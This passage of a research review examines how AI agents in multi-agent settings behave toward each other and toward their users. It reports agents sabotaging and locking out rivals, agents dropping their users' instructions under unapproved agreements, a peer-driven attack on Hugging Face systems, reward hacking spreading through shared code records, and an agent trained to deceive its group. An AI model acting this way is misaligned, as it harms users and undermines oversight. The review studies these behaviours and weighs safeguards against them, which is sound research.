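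Anthropic sorted the conflicts into four groups by outcome. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked out the others, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. The fourth group was never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while most with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were settled within two hours.

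The 98% figure covers only how the conflicts ended. Mythos models often locked the other agents out first, then restored their access and made peace. Greater ability seems to have helped them use force sooner as well as reach agreement. On a machine that real customers depend on, the conflict could cause damage before the agents made peace.

In the episodes that ended well, agents recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left written apologies, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. Anthropic suggests that the older models kept escalating because they didn't consider what the other agents were trying to do, but it did not vary the conditions to test this. One way to test it would be to tell the agents at the start that others might have different orders. If that stopped the sabotage, the main problem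 was missing information rather than the agents' determination to finish their own task.

The agents did not always resolve their conflicts in ways that served their users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that appeared neutral but would favour Rust, and the other two conceded when it won. In conceding, those two abandoned their users' instructions under an agreement that no user had approved. The agents could have ended the conflict without this problem by asking a person to decide.

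Some agents on the Hugging Face message board reacted like those in Anthropic's experiment. One found that something had changed despite its request to leave it alone, blamed somebody "reckless or malign" and decided to change it back immediately. Another handled a similar problem much better. A file its team needed had vanished, and the agent that owned the file was not responding. The second agent checked its own copy, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner later thanked it. The team's project was an attempt to cheat, but the procedure would suit legitimate work because it gave an absent colleague time to object and the change was easy to reverse.

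### Speaking up in controlled tests

We know more from experiments about whether agents report misconduct than about whether they block it or repair the damage. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams with a peer that cheated and recorded whether the agents' final reports mentioned the cheating. Among agents told to expect an auditor, 31% mentioned it, compared with 29% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

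The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in 90% of its reports without an expected audit and 97% with one, and Claude Sonnet in 87% either way. The other models did so in 0% to 20%. So the silence in the Hugging Face incident, where both models came from OpenAI, may not be typical of other developers' models. But these agents had to write a final report anyway, so they could mention the peer in one extra sentence, without finding a person to tell or interrupting their work. A final report also comes too late to prevent a destructive act.

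To stop a destructive act, an agent may have to persuade a group that is about to go ahead with it. Anthropic tested a related ability with groups of four agents that chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only individual members knew the decisive facts. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An agent could similarly be the only one in its group that knows a command will erase customers' data, and on most of these models the group would probably not act on that agent's knowledge. However, the test involved no wrongdoing, and a warning of serious harm might get more attention than a fact about a job candidate.

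An agent also has to judge which reports to believe before it steps in. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose between options such as travel routes using reports from four others. One of the four lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could detect this only by comparing overlapping reports. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as the lies became more frequent, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anyone who can mislead an agent can also use its power to block others. For example, a false warning that a colleague is destroying data could lead the agent to shut down the colleague's legitimate work.

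### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for their models' behaviour that leave little room for intervening by force. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to report rogue behaviour by any AI, including itself, to the people it is working for, even if they have not asked. Claude must not help other AI systems, including copies of itself, with such behaviour. Anthropic also treats its absolute prohibitions as limits on Claude's own actions, not as goals. For example, the ban on attacking critical infrastructure does not direct Claude to stop others from attacking it.

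Anthropic distinguishes this kind of reporting from whistleblowing to outsiders without permission. It accepts that such whistleblowing could be justified in principle, but tells Claude to rule it out for now. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could be serious and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibit a model from adopting certain goals on its own initiative, including enforcing laws or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. They also give no authority by default to text that reaches a model through its tools. By that rule, the "GO" on the message board was information about what another agent wanted and did not authorise any action.

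Under either set of rules, an agent that came across the Hugging Face attack should have refused to join. Under Anthropic's, it should also have told the people running the test. Neither set called for it to lock out the other agents. But some of the agents said they had no way to reach anyone, which would have made a duty to report of little use.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle, partly because laws are weak. It uses Jubb's definition of whistleblowing, in which somebody with privileged access discloses wrongdoing to an outside body that could correct it. By this definition, telling OpenAI about the attack would have been internal reporting, whereas telling Hugging Face would have been close to whistleblowing. Hugging Face could have acted on a warning, and it did lock the agents out on 13 July. The case for outside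 disclosure is strongest when the people inside are responsible for the wrongdoing or are not paying attention, but in those cases nobody inside can correct the agent if it has misunderstood.

### Whether agents should do more than refuse and report

The main argument for letting agents intervene directly is speed. An agent can delete a database in seconds, long before a person reads a report. Reports can also go unread, as they did in the DeepMind experiment where agents complained of cheating to a channel nobody monitored. Another agent working on the same system may be the only one able to stop the command.

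The Hugging Face attack is weaker support for this argument than it may seem. The agents set up their main message board late on 8 July, and the first successful intrusion came early on 11 July. A report that first night would have given people more than two days to shut the test down. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. OpenAI improved that monitoring after studying the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that a working alarm would have been enough.

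Direct intervention also requires very accurate judgement, because destructive acts are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions an agent sees is destructive, and the agent recognises 95% of those but also mistakes 2% of harmless actions for destructive ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would correctly block 95 and wrongly block 1,998. Blocking would be worthwhile only if each correct block prevented more than about 21 times as much harm as each mistaken one caused. That may well be true of blocking the deletion of a company's only copy of its data, but not of blocking most changes to shared code.

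Reporting has the same error rate, but a mistaken report usually wastes only somebody's time. If each of the 2,093 reports took two minutes to check, checking them all would take about 70 hours. People who mostly see false alarms may also stop reading carefully, so reporting everything could be almost as unhelpful as reporting nothing. Reports therefore need to be sorted by urgency.

Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistake at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a joint project, 18 of them independently gave their work the same name. If one agent mistakes a harmless update for an attack, the others may too, and if many of them try to block it at once, they could do more damage than the attack they feared. A second opinion from another copy would give little protection, but a different model or a person might notice the error.

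In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, agents stopped doing unreviewed favours when they were restricted to the changes their own task required. The same rule would also forbid useful help, such as restoring a colleague's deleted file or halting a command that was about to delete one.

A developer could make a narrow exception that lets an agent pause another agent's command for a few minutes if it already has permission to do so. The agent would have to tell a person and the other agent at once, and the pause would expire unless somebody confirmed it, so a mistake would cause only a short delay. The agent would not be allowed to delete another agent's work, lock its account or use access it had not been given. This would rule out the destructive action that OpenAI says some agents took against the data transfer, because an agent that damages Hugging Face's systems to protect them is still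 acting there without permission.

An agent competing for a shared machine could still abuse pausing by repeatedly pausing its rivals and calling each pause a precaution, so the system would need to record who paused what and limit how often an agent could do it. Rewarding each pause would make this worse, because an agent would then gain from treating unclear conduct as an attack. The rewards that OpenAI describes avoid that incentive because they go to agents that correctly identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely, all of which concern the agent's own conduct.

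Developers can also let a separate monitor, with no task of its own, stop an action. In OpenAI's new system, monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack, but not for a command that erases a database in seconds. Requiring approval before such a command runs is safer than relying on another agent to notice and interrupt it.

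## How reputation and imitation spread good and bad conduct

Agents can influence one another without reporting, punishing or blocking anyone. Reputation is a record of an agent's past conduct that others use to decide how to treat it. It can spread good conduct because agents benefit from being known to help others. Imitation spreads whatever an agent sees others do, good or bad.

### From one act to a reputation

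Researchers usually study reputation with the donation game, or donor game, in which a donor can give up $c$ points to give a recipient a larger benefit, $b$. In the usual version, the same two agents never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes how help can still come back through indirect reciprocity, in which A sees B help C and then helps B.

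Somebody has to judge B between those two steps. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 5, and that donors help only agents with a good reputation. If B refuses to help C, B keeps its 1 point, but an observer marks B as bad and the next donor turns B away. If B helps, it loses 1 point now and gains 5 later, which leaves it 4 points better off than if it had refused, even though nobody fines agents for refusing. Ye and Steinhardt's reliability scores are also a kind of reputation, but cover only an agent's reports.

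The observer needs a rule for judging. The table shows what three common rules make of a donor's choice.

| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

The rules differ only in how they treat dealings with bad agents. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) named the strictest of the three and noted that it still lets a bad agent recover its reputation with one correct choice.

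### Why refusing a bad agent must not count as bad

Suppose B, who has a good reputation, meets a known free-rider. Under image scoring, B ends with 4 points after helping and 0 after refusing, because the refusal makes B look bad to the next donor. B does better by helping, so the free-rider collects 5 points without giving any. Under simple standing, B ends with 4 points after helping and 5 after refusing. Under stern judging, B loses 1 point by helping and ends with 5 after refusing.

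Under image scoring, an agent that refuses to help a free-rider looks bad itself. The next donor may then refuse to help that agent and look bad too, so one free-rider can ruin the reputations of several agents that were only trying to enforce the norm.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes another weakness of image scoring. While everybody cooperates, agents that help indiscriminately earn as much as agents that check reputations, so the indiscriminate helpers can become the majority. Free-riders can then return, because hardly anyone is left to refuse them. This is another form of second-order free-riding, in which agents leave it to others to refuse free-riders rather than to fine them.

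People don't always follow standing, the theoretically better rule. In an experiment that Milinski reviews, each group contained one player with secret instructions never to give. Other players penalised those who had refused this player almost as often as image scoring predicts. Milinski suggests that simple standing demands too much information. To judge whether a refusal was justified, an observer must know who the recipient was, whether that recipient's own last refusal was justified, and so on. A net image score of +15 remains informative even if a few entries are missing. But a newer experiment on people, *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, found that refusing a bad recipient left the refuser's reputation unchanged, so the older result may not hold generally.

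### Which rules language models apply

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) worked out the rules 21 models use to judge others. They wrote 43,200 prompts in which a donor helps or refuses a recipient with a known reputation, and asked the models whether the donor was good or bad. Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients but differed on whether refusing them was good or bad, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models mostly leaned towards simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

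The researchers then simulated 100 players who judged each other by a given rule. A player could always help, never help, or help only those with a good reputation, and players tended to copy strategies that earned more. When the recipient gained five times what the helper gave up and everyone agreed on each player's reputation, players helped in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing and 51% under image scoring. They helped in 24% under shunning, a rule that condemns any dealings with a bad agent.

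Llama 3.3 70B's rule produced the most cooperation of the rules tested, but almost none when each player formed its own opinions. Suppose A thinks a recipient is bad and refuses to help, while B thinks the same recipient is good. Under stern judging, A approves of the refusal and B disapproves, so they now disagree about A as well. Image scoring avoids this because it ignores the recipient's reputation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule was close to image scoring and produced moderate cooperation whether or not players formed their own opinions.

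A developer therefore needs to know whether agents will share one record before choosing a judging rule. A platform could also do the judging itself and publish the result. According to the mathematical model in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, an institution of the right size and strictness can sustain as much cooperation as stern judging does, whichever rule the society uses.

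Asking a model to promote cooperation may not improve its judgement. When Pires and colleagues told several models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all of them moved towards image scoring, which supports less cooperation than simple standing when reputations are shared. The judgements of nearly all the models also varied with the gender and cultural background suggested by names in the prompt, so a reputation system run by a model could build in prejudice.

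Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a problem in which an agent shares a pot with two others who may have different reputations. Their mathematical analysis found that, under the most robust rules, an agent with a good reputation contributes if both others have good reputations and holds back if exactly one has a bad reputation. Both models instead approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back almost regardless of reputations. When told that holding back can be acceptable, they were more willing to approve of it if both others had bad reputations, but they still seldom approved if only one did.

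Wei and colleagues consider the models too forgiving. But strictness can also be harmful. Under 12 of the 128 most robust rules, a population with too few good reputations never recovers, because agents with bad reputations cannot find enough partners with good ones to restore their own.

Judging rules can also lead agents to favour their own group, as Chen found in language models. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, trained simple learning programs in a population with a majority of 45 and a minority of five. When all agents used stern judging for both groups, they learned to cooperate and the groups did about equally well. When agents used stern judging within their own group and image scoring for the other, often only the majority ended up receiving the benefits.

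### The donor game over generations

Those simulations used language models only as judges, if at all, whereas Vallinder and Hughes had the models play. In each generation, 12 copies of one model started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. A donor could give any share of its units, and the recipient received twice that amount. The donor saw what the recipient had given its last partner, what that partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps. The richest half then survived to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

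Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, GPT-4o became less cooperative in all five runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend. A typical GPT-4o strategy started by giving 20% of its units in the first generation and 6% in the tenth. Claude's cooperation rose sharply in three of its five runs, where first-generation agents had given 50% to 54% of their units on average, but not in the two where they had given 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial giving must pass a threshold for cooperation to grow, although five runs are too few to locate one.

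Some of the cooperation may have spread because generous agents survived, as the name "cultural evolution" suggests. But Claude's new agents also often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors they had read, while GPT-4o's wrote less generous ones. This tendency could make Claude's populations more generous and GPT-4o's less generous even if survivors were picked at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) repeats this caution and includes a condition without selection in its own, different experiment.

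In another version, donors could also punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs. Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents did so in only 0.06% of encounters and ended up somewhat richer, so either the threat of punishment was enough to produce the gain or the gain was partly luck.

All three models are long out of date, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the ten-generation game with current ones. The closest test is *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which used mostly 2025 models and a single generation. The agents were told to pursue their own long-term interest. In one condition, each recipient could post a public message about the donor, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no fixed end.

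| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Game theory predicts this pattern for selfish agents. Donors and recipients swap roles each round, so an agent that gives up $c$ now can receive $b$ next time. If a point next round is worth $\gamma$ points today, helping can pay when

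$$\gamma b \ge c,$$

but only if future partners learn of it. When the game had a known last round, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some of the others kept helping. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had found that reasoning models contributed less to a common pot. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that such models respond more to incentives, which lowers cooperation in some games and raises it in others.

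The researchers also added two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

Agents can also learn to cheat from a shared record. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, most of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. The experiments used about 12,400 separate agents. The headline count of 20,111 is higher because it includes some agents once for every round they played.

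Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code to fit particular tests and had to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer for that input. In team conditions, agents could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not.

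When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When that sentence was added to their instructions, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

Of the agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of that gap may come from the problems, since a problem that tempts one agent will tempt its teammates too. In a later experiment, Vaid therefore planted the cheats in the record.

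| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the difference may not hold across versions or settings.

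Rejecting a cheat made agents less likely to copy it, but many still did. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. That is about a third, compared with 7% of agents working alone.

Vaid suggests that agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, or may simply learn a method that works from the record. The sentence about acceptance increased cheating even when there was no cheat to copy, which supports the first explanation. Rejected cheats still spread, which supports the second. If both are right, a platform should remove rejected cheats from the record as well as label them, though nobody has tested whether that stops the spread.

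Honest agents had some influence too. In teams where the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater and no warning. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two reduced it to 2. An honest agent's note in the record itself had almost no effect. The chat warning was also less effective when the system had already accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents copying it, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled.

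Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with rates of 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat. How far cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the task, and every task here was a programming problem with one faulty test. The peer influence in the Hugging Face attack suggests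 that agents also follow each other in other settings, but it doesn't show how often.

### One bad agent in a stable group

One agent can also ruin a group that does not imitate it. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about the people who use AI. Users mostly wanted to help others in one set and mostly wanted to exploit them in another. The sets described the same tasks and settings and differed only in the users' motives.

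The researchers then placed five agents around a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately chose their catches, saw what everyone had taken and discussed it. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the stock returns to 100. Five agents without the special training kept this up for all 12 months in every run.

Replacing one of them with an agent trained on the exploitative articles made all 15 groups fail, after 3.7 months on average. That agent took 23.3 tons in the first month, while the others took 10. It privately planned to mislead them in every run, and it broke its promise in 82% of the months after it had promised a limit. In one run it decided in advance to exceed the limit by an amount it could "easily" explain away.

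The lake could collapse even if the other agents didn't copy the offender. After a first month like that, 36.7 tons remain and grow back to 73.4. If all five agents then take the agreed 10 tons each, 23.4 remain and grow to 46.8, less than the 50 they plan to take in the third month. The limit is sustainable only when the lake is full. To survive, the group would have had to stop the offender and cut the catch to about 7 tons each, but the game gave agents no way to fine or exclude anyone.

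Training agents on the articles about helpful users did not reliably keep groups going either. One such agent did no obvious damage, as 14 of 15 groups with one lasted the year. But when all five agents had that training, only 6 of 15 groups lasted, fewer than when none had it. The experiment also depends on groups being stable without a bad agent, and with another model, Olmo 3.1, such groups failed about half the time.

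The same training made models give less weight to a partner's good record if the partner belonged to a group with a bad reputation. In one game, a model could send up to \$10 to a partner, who might return some of it. Models trained on the exploitative articles saw that their partner had a record of ten fair exchanges. They sent \$7.30 if the partner was described simply as a person, but \$3.70 if the partner was described as a user of AI assistants.

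### Norms under harsh and rich conditions

The agents in *Social Priors* knew how the lake worked, but those in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) were not told the payoffs and had to learn from results. In each round, agents chose how hard to fish, could punish another at a loss to themselves, saw how some of their peers had done, and voted on a norm for the group. They also had to eat, and a group failed if any member starved or the fish ran out.

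How much restraint a group needs depends on how fast fish regrow. A stock of $R$ in a lake with room for $K$ regrows by

$$r R\left(1-\frac{R}{K}\right),$$

which peaks at $rK/4$ when the lake is half full, as in Ye and Steinhardt's fishery. In the harsh setting ($r=0.2$) a group could take at most 5% of capacity per round indefinitely, and in the rich one ($r=0.6$) 15%.

Each agent began with a short selfish or altruistic belief, such as preserving the lake for future generations. In the harsh setting, groups on the larger models lasted longer if they started out altruistic, while smaller models failed early with either belief. In the rich setting, smaller models did better when they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved, so their restraint did not help the group. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit in the rich setting by cautiously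 raising its catch, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o kept to conservative norms and lasted about 30 rounds.

Gupta and colleagues also removed the vote, the information about peers, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, groups that could only learn from peers lasted 18, and groups that could only vote lasted 27. Learning from successful peers is risky in a fishery because the agent that looks most successful may be taking too much. A vote lets the group choose a rule for everyone. Voting didn't help every model, and GPT-4o groups with only a vote lasted about 17 rounds.

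### Stated rules without enforcement

The groups that voted could still punish, so their results don't show how well a rule works without punishment. When Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment midway through a simulation with simple programmed agents, cooperation soon faded.

Vaid's experiments come closer to isolating the rule for language models, since most agents obeyed it until they saw in the record that the system accepted violations. Adding a notice that the record was only for information slightly reduced copying by GPT-4.1, from 86% to 80%. Explaining that the apparent success was worthless because the test was faulty reduced it to 44%.

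Reputation can enforce a rule without fines, as long as agents expect to need each other later. Milinski describes an experiment in which people alternated between a public goods game and a game in which they could give to one another. Those who held back in the public goods game received less help afterwards, and contributions stayed high. When the players learned that there would be no more rounds of giving, contributions collapsed.

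It is uncertain how well these simulations predict the behaviour of deployed agents. Models may recognise both the donor game and the punishment games, and Vallinder and Hughes add that some models may have been trained on more text about the donor game than others. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs to reduce this problem, but their runs were short. Most of the groups also consisted of copies of one model, whereas agents on an open platform will come from several developers and may judge the same act by different rules.
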